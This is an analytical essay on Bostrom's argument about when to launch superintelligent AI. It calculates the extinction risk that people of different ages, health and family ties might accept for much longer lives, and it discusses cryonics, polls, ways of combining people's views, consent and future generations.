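One forum critic called non-AI life extension the most reasonable alternative way to save people's lives, and objected that the paper treated it as a side calculation instead of including its probability in the main analysis. The critic thought the paper reflected the standpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. A defender pointed to the calculations for lower death rates. The critic replied that these show what would follow if death rates fell but don't estimate how likely that is in the next 20 to 40 years, so the main results in effect assume a chance close to zero.

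Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timelines for existing people. But technical progress has been slow, and expensive treatments would be unlikely to make much difference worldwide. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he considers another reason to make any pause as late as possible. He acknowledged that his reply contained no probability.

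The critic's complaint is justified for anyone young, whose now-or-never threshold is almost meaningless without an estimate of this chance.

Death rates could also rise before the launch. Bostrom thinks a dramatic change around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be for the worse, because AI just short of AGI could spread bioweapons or help to start a major war. If the death rate doubled from 2.5% to 5% a year, the best pause in the same scenario would shorten from 1.3 years to 6.6 months at a 20% risk. An extra 2.5-percentage-point yearly risk of death would change the risk worth accepting most for the young. If a successful launch removed that extra danger, and safety improved by 10% a year, the highest risk the 20-year-old should accept today would rise from 0.3% to about 19%, and the 85-year-old's would rise from 46% to 52%.

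### Cryonics

Several readers asked why Bostrom's paper ignored cryonics. One pointed out that the argument for launching AI becomes an argument for cryonics if the chance of doom is replaced by the chance that cryonics fails. This reader considered cryonics clearly better because it does not involve "possibly murdering everyone in a mad bid for immortality". Cryonics also puts none of a person's remaining years at risk, since the freezing happens after death.

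Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best timelines, and thought there was a somewhat decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone signs up, and he called the social obstacles formidable. He added that dropping out of society for an unknown period makes the idea less attractive.

Suppose the alternative to a launch today is a safe one in ten years, after which the frozen have some chance c of revival and a 1,400-year life. The threshold becomes

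p* = (1 − S(T))(1 − c) − A(T)/V.

A 10% chance of revival lowers the patient's threshold from 99.9% to 90% and the 85-year-old's from 76.5% to 69%. A 50% chance lowers them to 50% and 38%. The 20-year-old's threshold is already close to zero, so it can't fall much further. Both chances of revival are invented.

For a purely selfish patient, cryonics is the better choice only if it is more likely to work than the launch. The chance of revival must be at least about 50% if the launch has a 50% risk of extinction, but only about 5% if the risk is 95%. The critics' case is much stronger for anyone who cares about other people, because a failed revival harms nobody else.

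Cryonics can also favour a launch. If only transformative AI could revive frozen patients, their revival would depend on someone eventually building it, and a patient who died before a cure arrived could still benefit from a successful launch. If the cure took five years to arrive and gave the patient a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a 10% chance of revival would raise the highest extinction risk the patient could accept, in a choice between launching now and never, from 90.4% to 99.3%.

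### Unequal access to the benefits

A successful launch might produce treatments that many people never receive. One reader suggested that elites might capture them or whole countries might be excluded, among other possible reasons. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but says such questions are outside the paper's scope.

Let a be the chance that a person gets the medicine if the launch succeeds, and suppose that they otherwise live an ordinary life. The now-or-never threshold is then

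p* = a(V − L)/(L + a(V − L)).

| Chance of access | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 91.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69.4% | 95.9% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 18.5% | 69.9% | 93.3% |

Poor access lowers the 20-year-old's threshold most, because they risk the most years of ordinary life for an uncertain benefit. But the table assumes that those who get the medicine get it immediately. If the patient had to wait ten years for prices to fall, their threshold would be about 6%, even if everyone eventually got the medicine.

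In the reader's extreme example, only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. Someone with 40 years left and the same chance as anyone else of being one of the 3,000 should accept a risk of at most about 0.001%, while a billionaire with 40 years left could accept 97.1%.

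## Do older and seriously ill people favour faster AI?

Surveys give little sign that older people favour faster AI. Older Americans are less pessimistic about AI than young adults and more hopeful about its effect on medical research, but most of them think it is advancing too quickly. There is even less evidence on seriously ill people. None of the survey results below reports their views separately, and no respondents were asked to weigh a risk of extinction against a longer life, so the results are only an indirect test of the thresholds.

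### What people of different ages say

A self-interested person choosing between launching AI today and a safe launch in ten years could accept an extinction risk of up to 0.2% at age 20, 4.8% at 50 and 77% at 85. If people's views followed these thresholds, support for faster AI would rise steeply late in life.

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly" and only 2% "too slowly". The share choosing "too quickly" barely varied with age, ranging from 61% to 65% across age groups (*How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, by the same researchers, 2026).

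Other polls show differences between age groups, but not always in the same direction. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people of 60 or older, as the thresholds predict, but gives no percentages by age. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll of registered voters in which those over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI use was moving too fast. And YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

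Answers to questions about AI's effects vary more clearly with age. The table comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two online surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. For the questions about AI's impact, respondents looked ten years ahead.

| Age | AI's impact on the US will be negative | AI's impact on medical research will be positive | Worried about losing work to AI | Government has done too little to regulate AI |
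|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 47% | 43% | 29% | 74% |
| 30–49 | 42% | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| 50–64 | 40% | 63% | 28% | 67% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 63% | 8% | 70% |

(The first and last columns are from June and July, the other two from February and March. With only about 200 people under 30 in each survey, differences of a few points mean little.)

The first two columns seem consistent with self-interest, since the people who most need new medicine are the most hopeful about it. But the third column suggests a more ordinary explanation: most people over 65 have stopped working, so AI can't take their jobs. Their hopes for medicine also don't seem to make them want fewer restrictions. Only 6% of them said that the government regulates AI too much, compared with 9% of the youngest group.

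The age gap is also too new for life expectancy to explain it. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 30% of adults under 30 said in 2023 that AI does more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. By 2026, the figures were 47% for adults under 30 and 39% for all adults. Young adults went from less negative than average to more negative in three years, but people's remaining life expectancy changed little in that time.

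In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These figures cover adults of all ages, but majorities this large must include many older people.

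An older person can have self-interested reasons to want AI to slow down. Most people over 65 are in their late sixties or seventies, and the extinction risk they could accept becomes very high only at older ages. Even a 70-year-old can do best by waiting a couple of years for a safer launch. A proper test of the model would need separate poll results for people over 80 and for people with a short prognosis, along with their estimates of the risk.

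### Why views might depart from self-interest

Bostrom expects people's stated preferences to differ from narrow self-interest for several reasons. People may disagree about how risky AI is or how good life would be afterwards. They may care about particular other people or future generations, misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable. Some may want AI sooner for glory, profit or influence.

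Beliefs about the benefits are probably the most important of these for the very old. Suppose an 85-year-old thinks a successful launch has only a 1% chance of giving them 1,400 more years and would otherwise leave their life as it is. Their threshold for launching now rather than safely in ten years falls from 77% to about 54%. It falls to about 14% if they put the chance at one in a thousand, and to zero if they don't believe in rejuvenation at all. Someone who has never heard a serious argument that ageing might be reversible presumably has a threshold close to zero.

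The Pew results fit this explanation. Only 17% of people over 65 expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, fewer than in any other age group, and 29% weren't sure. Set beside the 63% who expect AI to help medical research, this suggests that many older people expect better medicine but not much benefit for themselves. (The two questions come from different surveys, so the comparison is loose. Some people over 65 may also have reasoned that they won't be alive for most of those 20 years.)

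Self-interest may also have little influence because one person can do so little to change when AGI arrives. The contributor who simulated their own future in 2023 guessed that healthy living could raise a person's chance of surviving until AGI by about one percentage point. A person's work on AI safety might lower the chance of doom by a few millionths. Answering a poll changes even less, so respondents have little reason to work out which answer would serve them best.

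Concern for humanity's future can greatly lower the extinction risk an old person should accept, because they might die while waiting for a safe launch, but the delay does humanity very little harm. If a safe launch will be available in ten years, and the 85-year-old values humanity's survival as much as their own 1,400 years, they should accept a risk of at most about 38% today, instead of 77%. If they value it ten times as much, the limit is 7%.

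### A grandparent's threshold

Now suppose that the 85-year-old cares about nobody except themselves and a 20-year-old grandchild, and counts a year of the grandchild's life as equal to a year of their own. A launch today with a risk p is worth 2(1 − p) × 1,400 years to them. Because both people would gain the same life expectancy from a successful launch, the grandparent's threshold is simply the average of the two separate ones:

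p* = (76.5% + 0.2%)/2 ≈ 38%.

Having one grandchild therefore halves the maximum risk the grandparent should accept to avoid waiting ten years for a safe launch. With four grandchildren of the same age, the limit is about 15%. If the grandparent has one grandchild but gives the child's prospects half weight, the limit is 51%.

How much the grandchild matters depends on the alternative and on the size of the gain.

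| Choice | 85-year-old alone | With one grandchild |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now or never, 1,400 years | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Launch now or never, 20 extra years each | 77% | 38% |
| Launch now or safely in ten years, 1,400 years | 77% | 38% |
| Launch now or at the best later date, risk falling by 10% a year | 46% | about 30% |

Considering a grandchild's interests hardly changes the acceptable risk if the alternative is never launching and success would end ageing, because the grandchild too would die of old age without the technology. It changes the acceptable risk a lot if the grandchild could wait for a safer launch, or would be risking 59 years to gain only 20.

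Bostrom points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents and may want AI sooner for their sake, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. In the example they cancel exactly, because a 20-year-old who gives the grandparent equal weight has a threshold of 38% instead of 0.2%, the same as the grandparent's.

If people in families cared about each other this much, their views on the pace of AI would not vary with age, which is roughly what Pew found. That doesn't show that love for relatives is the reason, since ignorance or indifference would produce the same result.

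For most young people the effect is probably smaller than in the example, because the people closest to them are middle-aged. A 20-year-old who gives equal weight to two 50-year-old parents should accept only about a 3% risk to avoid waiting ten years. Concern for friends is harder to assess. Bostrom notes that the very old may have lost many friends and the very young haven't had time to make many.

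### How reluctant are very old patients to give up time?

In 1998, Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues published a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over from several medical centres. Most would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study was not about AI, but it is the best evidence here about people who are both old and ill.

The people who made decisions for the patients underestimated this reluctance. Anyone who argues for faster AI on behalf of old and sick people could easily make the same mistake by assuming that frail people place little value on their remaining months.

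The study doesn't show that such patients would refuse a dangerous launch. They were asked to give up a definite amount of time for better health, whereas a launch offers a chance of living much longer. A strong attachment to life can lead someone to refuse that trade and still accept the launch. Suppose a patient with six years left would give up exactly one month in twelve for excellent health. If the alternative is never launching, the formula gives them a threshold of about 79% for 20 extra years in excellent health, slightly higher than for someone who is already healthy.

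The patients may also have answered as they did because some people hate to give up time they already have, whatever they are offered in return. Such people would probably turn down the gamble as well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask about a treatment that might kill the patient immediately but might give them decades. They could ask 85-year-olds and terminally ill patients this without mentioning AI, and the answers would be more useful than another poll about whether AI is moving too fast.

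### The view that people may not admit to

In 2023 a forum user openly proposed what the thresholds imply. They wanted the world to balance caution against recklessness so that AGI would arrive at the last moment when it could still save them and the people close to them. They thought this position was logically consistent and matched how most people behave, since most people care far more about their families than about distant generations. Yet they had never met anyone else who expressed it, and the few times they had raised it in person, listeners seemed suspicious or hostile.

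The proposal is more cautious than it sounds, because it would delay AI for as long as the author's family can wait. But nobody knows how long that is, and the oldest member of the family can wait the least. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, a 40-year-old considering only their own interests does best to wait 19 years. If they give equal weight to an 85-year-old parent, the best wait is about four years.

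Some commenters accepted the author's selfish aim but not the conclusion. One thought AGI was already close enough that making it safer would improve the author's own odds more than speeding it up, and suggested cryonics as another option. Another replied that the "close ones" would be hard to persuade to choose cryonics, citing a 95-year-old grandfather in India who could not be persuaded and had no facility nearby.

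Another commenter didn't want their own life expectancy to determine the timing of AGI, and believed that most decent people would die to save their civilisation from extinction. In the long argument that followed, a critic said that values will probably keep drifting even if the first powerful AI systems share ours, so solving alignment may only postpone a future humans wouldn't recognise as good. In that case, saving the people now alive would seem more important by comparison.

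Another person who replied suspected that most people who say they would sacrifice themselves don't really understand what dying means until they receive a terminal diagnosis. If so, surveys of mostly healthy adults are a poor guide to what dying people want. This is one person's intuition, but the hospital study does at least show that other people are bad at guessing how very old patients value their time.

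The post's author also suggested that many people might hold the same view but keep quiet because admitting it would harm them, and that this might explain part of the disagreement between those who want to pause AI and those who want to speed it up. The author said they had no idea how plausible this was, but noted that supporters of acceleration are often already anonymous, so they have less reason to hide their motives.

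The surveys can't settle the matter either. Very few people ask for faster AI, even in online questionnaires, which are fairly private. But a healthy 30-year-old who secretly held the author's view would want a long delay, and could honestly tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

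## Whose threshold should count when everyone runs the same risk?

Adding up everyone's expected years of life would justify about 0.68 percentage points of extra extinction risk to bring a safe launch one year closer. A majority of purely self-interested people would accept only about 0.06 points. Giving extra weight to the worse off can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether that means people with few years left or people who have lived few years so far. No way of combining people's thresholds settles whether anyone may impose the risk on those who haven't agreed to it.

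### Adding up years or counting votes

A patient who accepts a 50% risk of dying in surgery risks only their own life. Launching the AI exposes everyone to the same risk at the same time, so a single limit has to apply to both a 20-year-old who would accept at most 0.2% and an 85-year-old who would accept up to 77%.

One way to get a single limit is to add up everyone's expected years of life. If a successful launch gives everyone the same life expectancy, the combined threshold is the average of the individual ones. About 0.75% of people die each year, and subtracting 0.07 percentage points for the ordinary year that people live during the delay leaves a combined threshold of 0.68%.

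People could also vote, each supporting the earlier launch if the extra risk is below their own limit. Limits rise with age after early childhood, so the person of median age would decide the result. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* puts the median age worldwide at 31.1. American death rates at 25 and 40 imply a rate of roughly 0.13% a year at 31, which gives a limit of 0.06 percentage points. Death rates at that age are higher in many poorer countries, but doubling the rate would raise the limit to only 0.19 percentage points.

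The table applies both methods, and a third that requires everyone to agree, to the choices from earlier sections. It assumes 1,400 years of life after success and that people care only about themselves.

| Method | Extra risk for a safe launch one year sooner (percentage points) | Launch now or safely in ten years | Launch now or at the best later date, risk falling by 10% a year | Launch now or never |
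|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | none | none | none | about 94% |
| Majority vote | 0.06 | about 1% | 0.6% | 96.5% |
| Total years of life | 0.68 | 6.5% | 6% | 97.1% |

The method hardly matters in the last column, because everyone would eventually die without the technology. It matters a great deal when the launch can be delayed. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, waiting about 18 years is best for the median person, but waiting about 11 years gives the highest total.

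The two methods differ so much because a minority of people, most of them old, bear most of the cost of waiting. A one-year delay costs the 85-year-old about 108 expected years of life and the 20-year-old nothing, yet each has one vote. (If only adults could vote, the median voter would be about 40, with a limit of about 0.15 points.)

Majority rule can also allow more risk than adding up everyone's years. Suppose the three reference people must choose between launching now and never launching, and success would add only 20 years to each life. Two of the three would accept a 77% risk, so a majority vote would allow it. Adding up their years gives a limit of 48%, because the 20-year-old has 59 of the group's 66 remaining years to lose but only one vote.

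### Both choices impose a loss on someone

Suppose a safe launch will be possible in ten years, but the 85-year-old can force the 20-year-old to accept a launch today with a 50% risk of extinction. Compared with waiting, the 85-year-old would gain about 370 expected years and the 20-year-old would lose about 700. If the 20-year-old imposed the delay instead, the 85-year-old would lose about 370 expected years and the 20-year-old would gain about 700.

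Commenters on Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether the two impositions are morally alike. One argued that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another replied that delayed progress is a forgone benefit, not a harm, because people sue a factory whose emissions gave them cancer but not a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure. The first commenter compared a legally enforced pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head, which most people would call harming the patient.

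The surgeon example shows that preventing a rescue can be a harm, but it leaves out the reason for the pause, which is that the surgeon might kill everyone else in the hospital. Someone who thinks causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one would lower the limit from 0.68 points per year of delay to about 0.07, close to what the self-interested majority would accept.

### Priority to the worse off

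Many welfare economists and philosophers hold a view called prioritarianism, that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom cites Derek Parfit's 1997 article on equality and priority. This view differs from the idea that extra years have diminishing value to the person who lives them. A poor person may get more out of $100 than a rich person, but a prioritarian would favour the poor person even if both benefited equally.

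Bostrom argues that this view supports an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people have more time to wait, but this only partly offsets their shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average.

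How age itself should count is less clear. Bostrom considers three measures of how fortunate a person is in length of life: years left, years already lived, and expected total lifespan. They identify different people as the worst off. The table adds the effect on a group made up of one 20-year-old, one 85-year-old and one terminally ill 40-year-old, choosing between a launch today and a safe one in ten years. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to the measure, so someone with half as many years counts twice as much. (This is only one of many possible weightings.)

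| Measure | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill 40-year-old | Group's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | – | – | – | 59% |
| Years left | 59 | 6 | 1 | 95% |
| Years already lived | 20 | 85 | 40 | 39% |
| Expected total lifespan | 79 | 91 | 41 | 68% |

The levels are high because two of the three people are close to death. The important result is their range, from 39% to 95%, for the same people facing the same choice.

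Bostrom rejects counting years already lived. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old might have a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, with only one dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. Their claims are equal if total lifespan counts, and the 20-year-old's is stronger if years left count, because the 20-year-old has fewer left without treatment.

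The example is persuasive, but total lifespan doesn't clearly favour an early launch. Bostrom thinks it does in wealthy countries, because today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress and so can expect longer lives than people who are now about 80. The very oldest also have long total lifespans, since they have already outlived most of their generation. Without further medical progress, the result reverses. At 2024 death rates, Americans can expect to reach about 80 if they are now 20, 82 if they are 50 and nearly 92 if they are 85, so the young have shorter expected lifespans. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern further, and Bostrom leaves the overall effect there open.

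The old would have a stronger claim to priority if a breakthrough against ageing were coming even without AI. If it were due in 20 years, people who would die before then would be far less fortunate than those who would live to benefit from it.

### Fair innings

On the "fair innings" view, everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan, and scarce healthcare should go first to people who would otherwise not live that long. Bostrom associates this view with the philosopher John Harris (1985) and the health economist Alan Williams (1997).

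It mostly favours delaying a launch, because a catastrophe would deprive the 20-year-old of the normal lifespan that the 85-year-old has already had. If the interests of people over seventy counted for a quarter as much as other people's, a group of one 20-year-old and one 85-year-old should accept a risk of up to 15%, instead of 38%, to avoid waiting ten years for a safe launch.

The terminally ill 40-year-old, however, has the strongest claim on this view, because they will die about 30 years short of seventy, while most healthy 20-year-olds will reach it. Fair innings therefore supports speed for the sake of people who are dying young and caution for the sake of the healthy. There are far more healthy young people, so the view lowers the limit for the population as a whole.

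The fair innings argument also has an awkward consequence once lives can be much longer. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be longer too, so someone who died at 85 would have missed most of theirs.

### If the people in charge are always middle-aged

Bostrom fears that healthy, middle-aged decision-makers might keep postponing the launch, and the timing model gives an idea of how long. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, a 50-year-old who stays in charge will want to launch in about ten years, because their death rate rises as they wait. If successors keep taking over so that the person in charge is always 50, the launch comes after about 18 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is 15 years with the same person in charge and 27 years with successive 50-year-olds.

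That delay is long for the old and ill, but it is finite. Stalled safety research wouldn't prolong it indefinitely, because a self-interested 50-year-old gains less from waiting as progress slows and so accepts a higher risk. An indefinite delay would need another cause, such as procrastination.

### Consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He contrasts the driver, who asks the passengers first, with the head of an AI company, who has asked few or none of the eight billion people that a new system might endanger.

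Medical ethics requires a patient's informed consent, but this rule is hard to extend to a whole population. Letting every person refuse would make any project that affects many people impossible, but without that right some people bear a risk they never accepted. Häggström concludes that the standard here should be collective rather than individual consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

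In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suggests that a launch should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. That would be a demanding test if people voted in their own interest. If two-thirds of everyone alive had to agree, the deciding voter would be about 20 and would accept no extinction risk to bring a safe launch a year closer. The same voters would still overwhelmingly prefer a 50% risk to never having the technology, so the wording of the ballot would matter as much as the size of the majority.

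A vote on extinction risk would also have to cover the whole course of AI development, not just the next system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new AI model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance of extinction would be slightly above 50%.

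### Objections to leaving out what people want

Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, objected that counting quality-adjusted years ignores much of what people care about, which may include their children having happy lives, the world not ending, or living in a world they understand. Kulveit added that the surgery comparison has a utilitarian planner make the decision without considering the patient's wishes.

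Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for parents favours an earlier one. He added that AI might make the world easier to understand by explaining it. He said the wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had left for possible future work. He answered the point about the planner by saying that one can study how a choice affects people's interests without saying who should make it, just as a patient can use an analysis of an operation and still decide alone.

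This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the omitted preference makes a large difference. A person who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for humanity's sake would wait years longer than is optimal in the self-interested model.

Häggström makes a similar criticism more angrily. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would reject the question rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He opposes overruling them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, which he considers paternalism. He is also "infuriated" that Bostrom can present reckless conclusions and then disown them as mere results of a chosen moral view, and he calls it elitist that the paper does not discuss consent.

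The paper states its limits and says it supports no particular policy. But it also offers the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot, and people repeat slogans more than caveats. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom called that plausible and said he had no comparative advantage in staying "on message".

### Is it like killing others to survive?

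In the same reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete morality. He said it might be one of the views in a "moral parliament", which handles moral uncertainty by giving several ethical views some influence each. Another commenter quoted this but still found the view a baffling choice, comparing it to the choice of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. Bostrom answered that governments already act on something narrower, since they care mostly about their own living citizens. The commenter accepted that governments favour the living, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

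The comparison is unfair to the person-affecting view, which counts the life of every existing person, including those a launch would kill. Some people hold that view as a form of altruism. The comparison fits pure self-interest much better, because a selfish 85-year-old who launched at a 50% risk would be risking the lives of young people who could safely wait.

The same critic argued that earlier generations, applying this reasoning, would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably gone extinct. That is wrong for very slim chances. A person with 40 years left and a one-in-a-million chance of having 1,400 instead should accept a risk of only about 0.003%. But a 1% chance would justify a 25% risk. If ten generations in turn took that gamble, each reasonably for its own members, humanity would have only about a 6% chance of surviving them all.

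The objection based on killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years also applies to the timing models. Its author pointed out that any risk remaining at the chosen launch date can be restated as a number of certain deaths. The representative person launches at an 18.6% risk, which is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people for certain. Most people wouldn't accept such a plan even if the victims were chosen at random or whole families were spared together.

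Bostrom's distinction between such killing and allowing progress to continue may be sound, but it can also be used against launching. A company that launches a dangerous system introduces a new risk of death, whereas nobody introduced the old age that kills people during a pause. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, that is a reason to accept less risk than the models imply is acceptable.

### Future generations

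Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, while a delay of a few years would not, so anyone who counts those lives has a reason to wait longer. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths if only people now alive are counted, and ten billion using Bostrom's earlier estimate of 10 million billion possible future people on Earth.

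Even a modest concern for the future lowers the limit. If society valued humanity's later survival as much as the long lives of everyone now living, it should accept at most 0.34 percentage points of extra risk to avoid each year of delay, instead of 0.68. If it valued later survival ten times as much, the limit would be 0.06. One forum contributor who gives great weight to the long run would still accept some risk. That contributor put the limit at 0.002 if ordinary deaths were the only harm from waiting, but at 0.1 after allowing for the danger that a war or pandemic might leave the world less able to handle AI.

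A commenter who favours faster AI development objected that, next to such huge numbers of possible people, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future lives but now considers it impractical and unnecessary, because the danger to people already living is reason enough to act.

### What one person can do

Nobody reading these thresholds can choose the launch date. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the 2023 simulation, lists what an individual can do: work on AI safety, live healthily and avoid dangerous activities, arrange to have their brain preserved, or try to delay or accelerate AI. It ranks safety work and healthy living well above acceleration, even for most people who are selfish.

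The timing model gives the same result for the young. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, safety work reduces that risk by 10% a year, and one person's efforts could bring the launch forward by an hour (an invented figure). The 20-year-old's chance of a long life would fall by about two in a million, because losing an hour of safety work lowers it more than waiting an hour less raises it. The 85-year-old's chance would rise by about six in a million.

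The simulation's author estimates that one person's safety work is also worth at least a few millionths, or "microdooms". Acceleration and safety work would therefore be worth about the same to the 85-year-old, so the author's ranking may not hold for the very old. Both are tiny compared with the author's guess for healthy living, which is one percentage point, or 10,000 millionths.

A purely selfish person should therefore exercise and drive carefully rather than work on AI safety. But averting one microdoom also saves about 8,000 other lives on average, so someone who valued a stranger's life at a millionth of their own would have nearly as much reason to do that much safety work as to look after their health.
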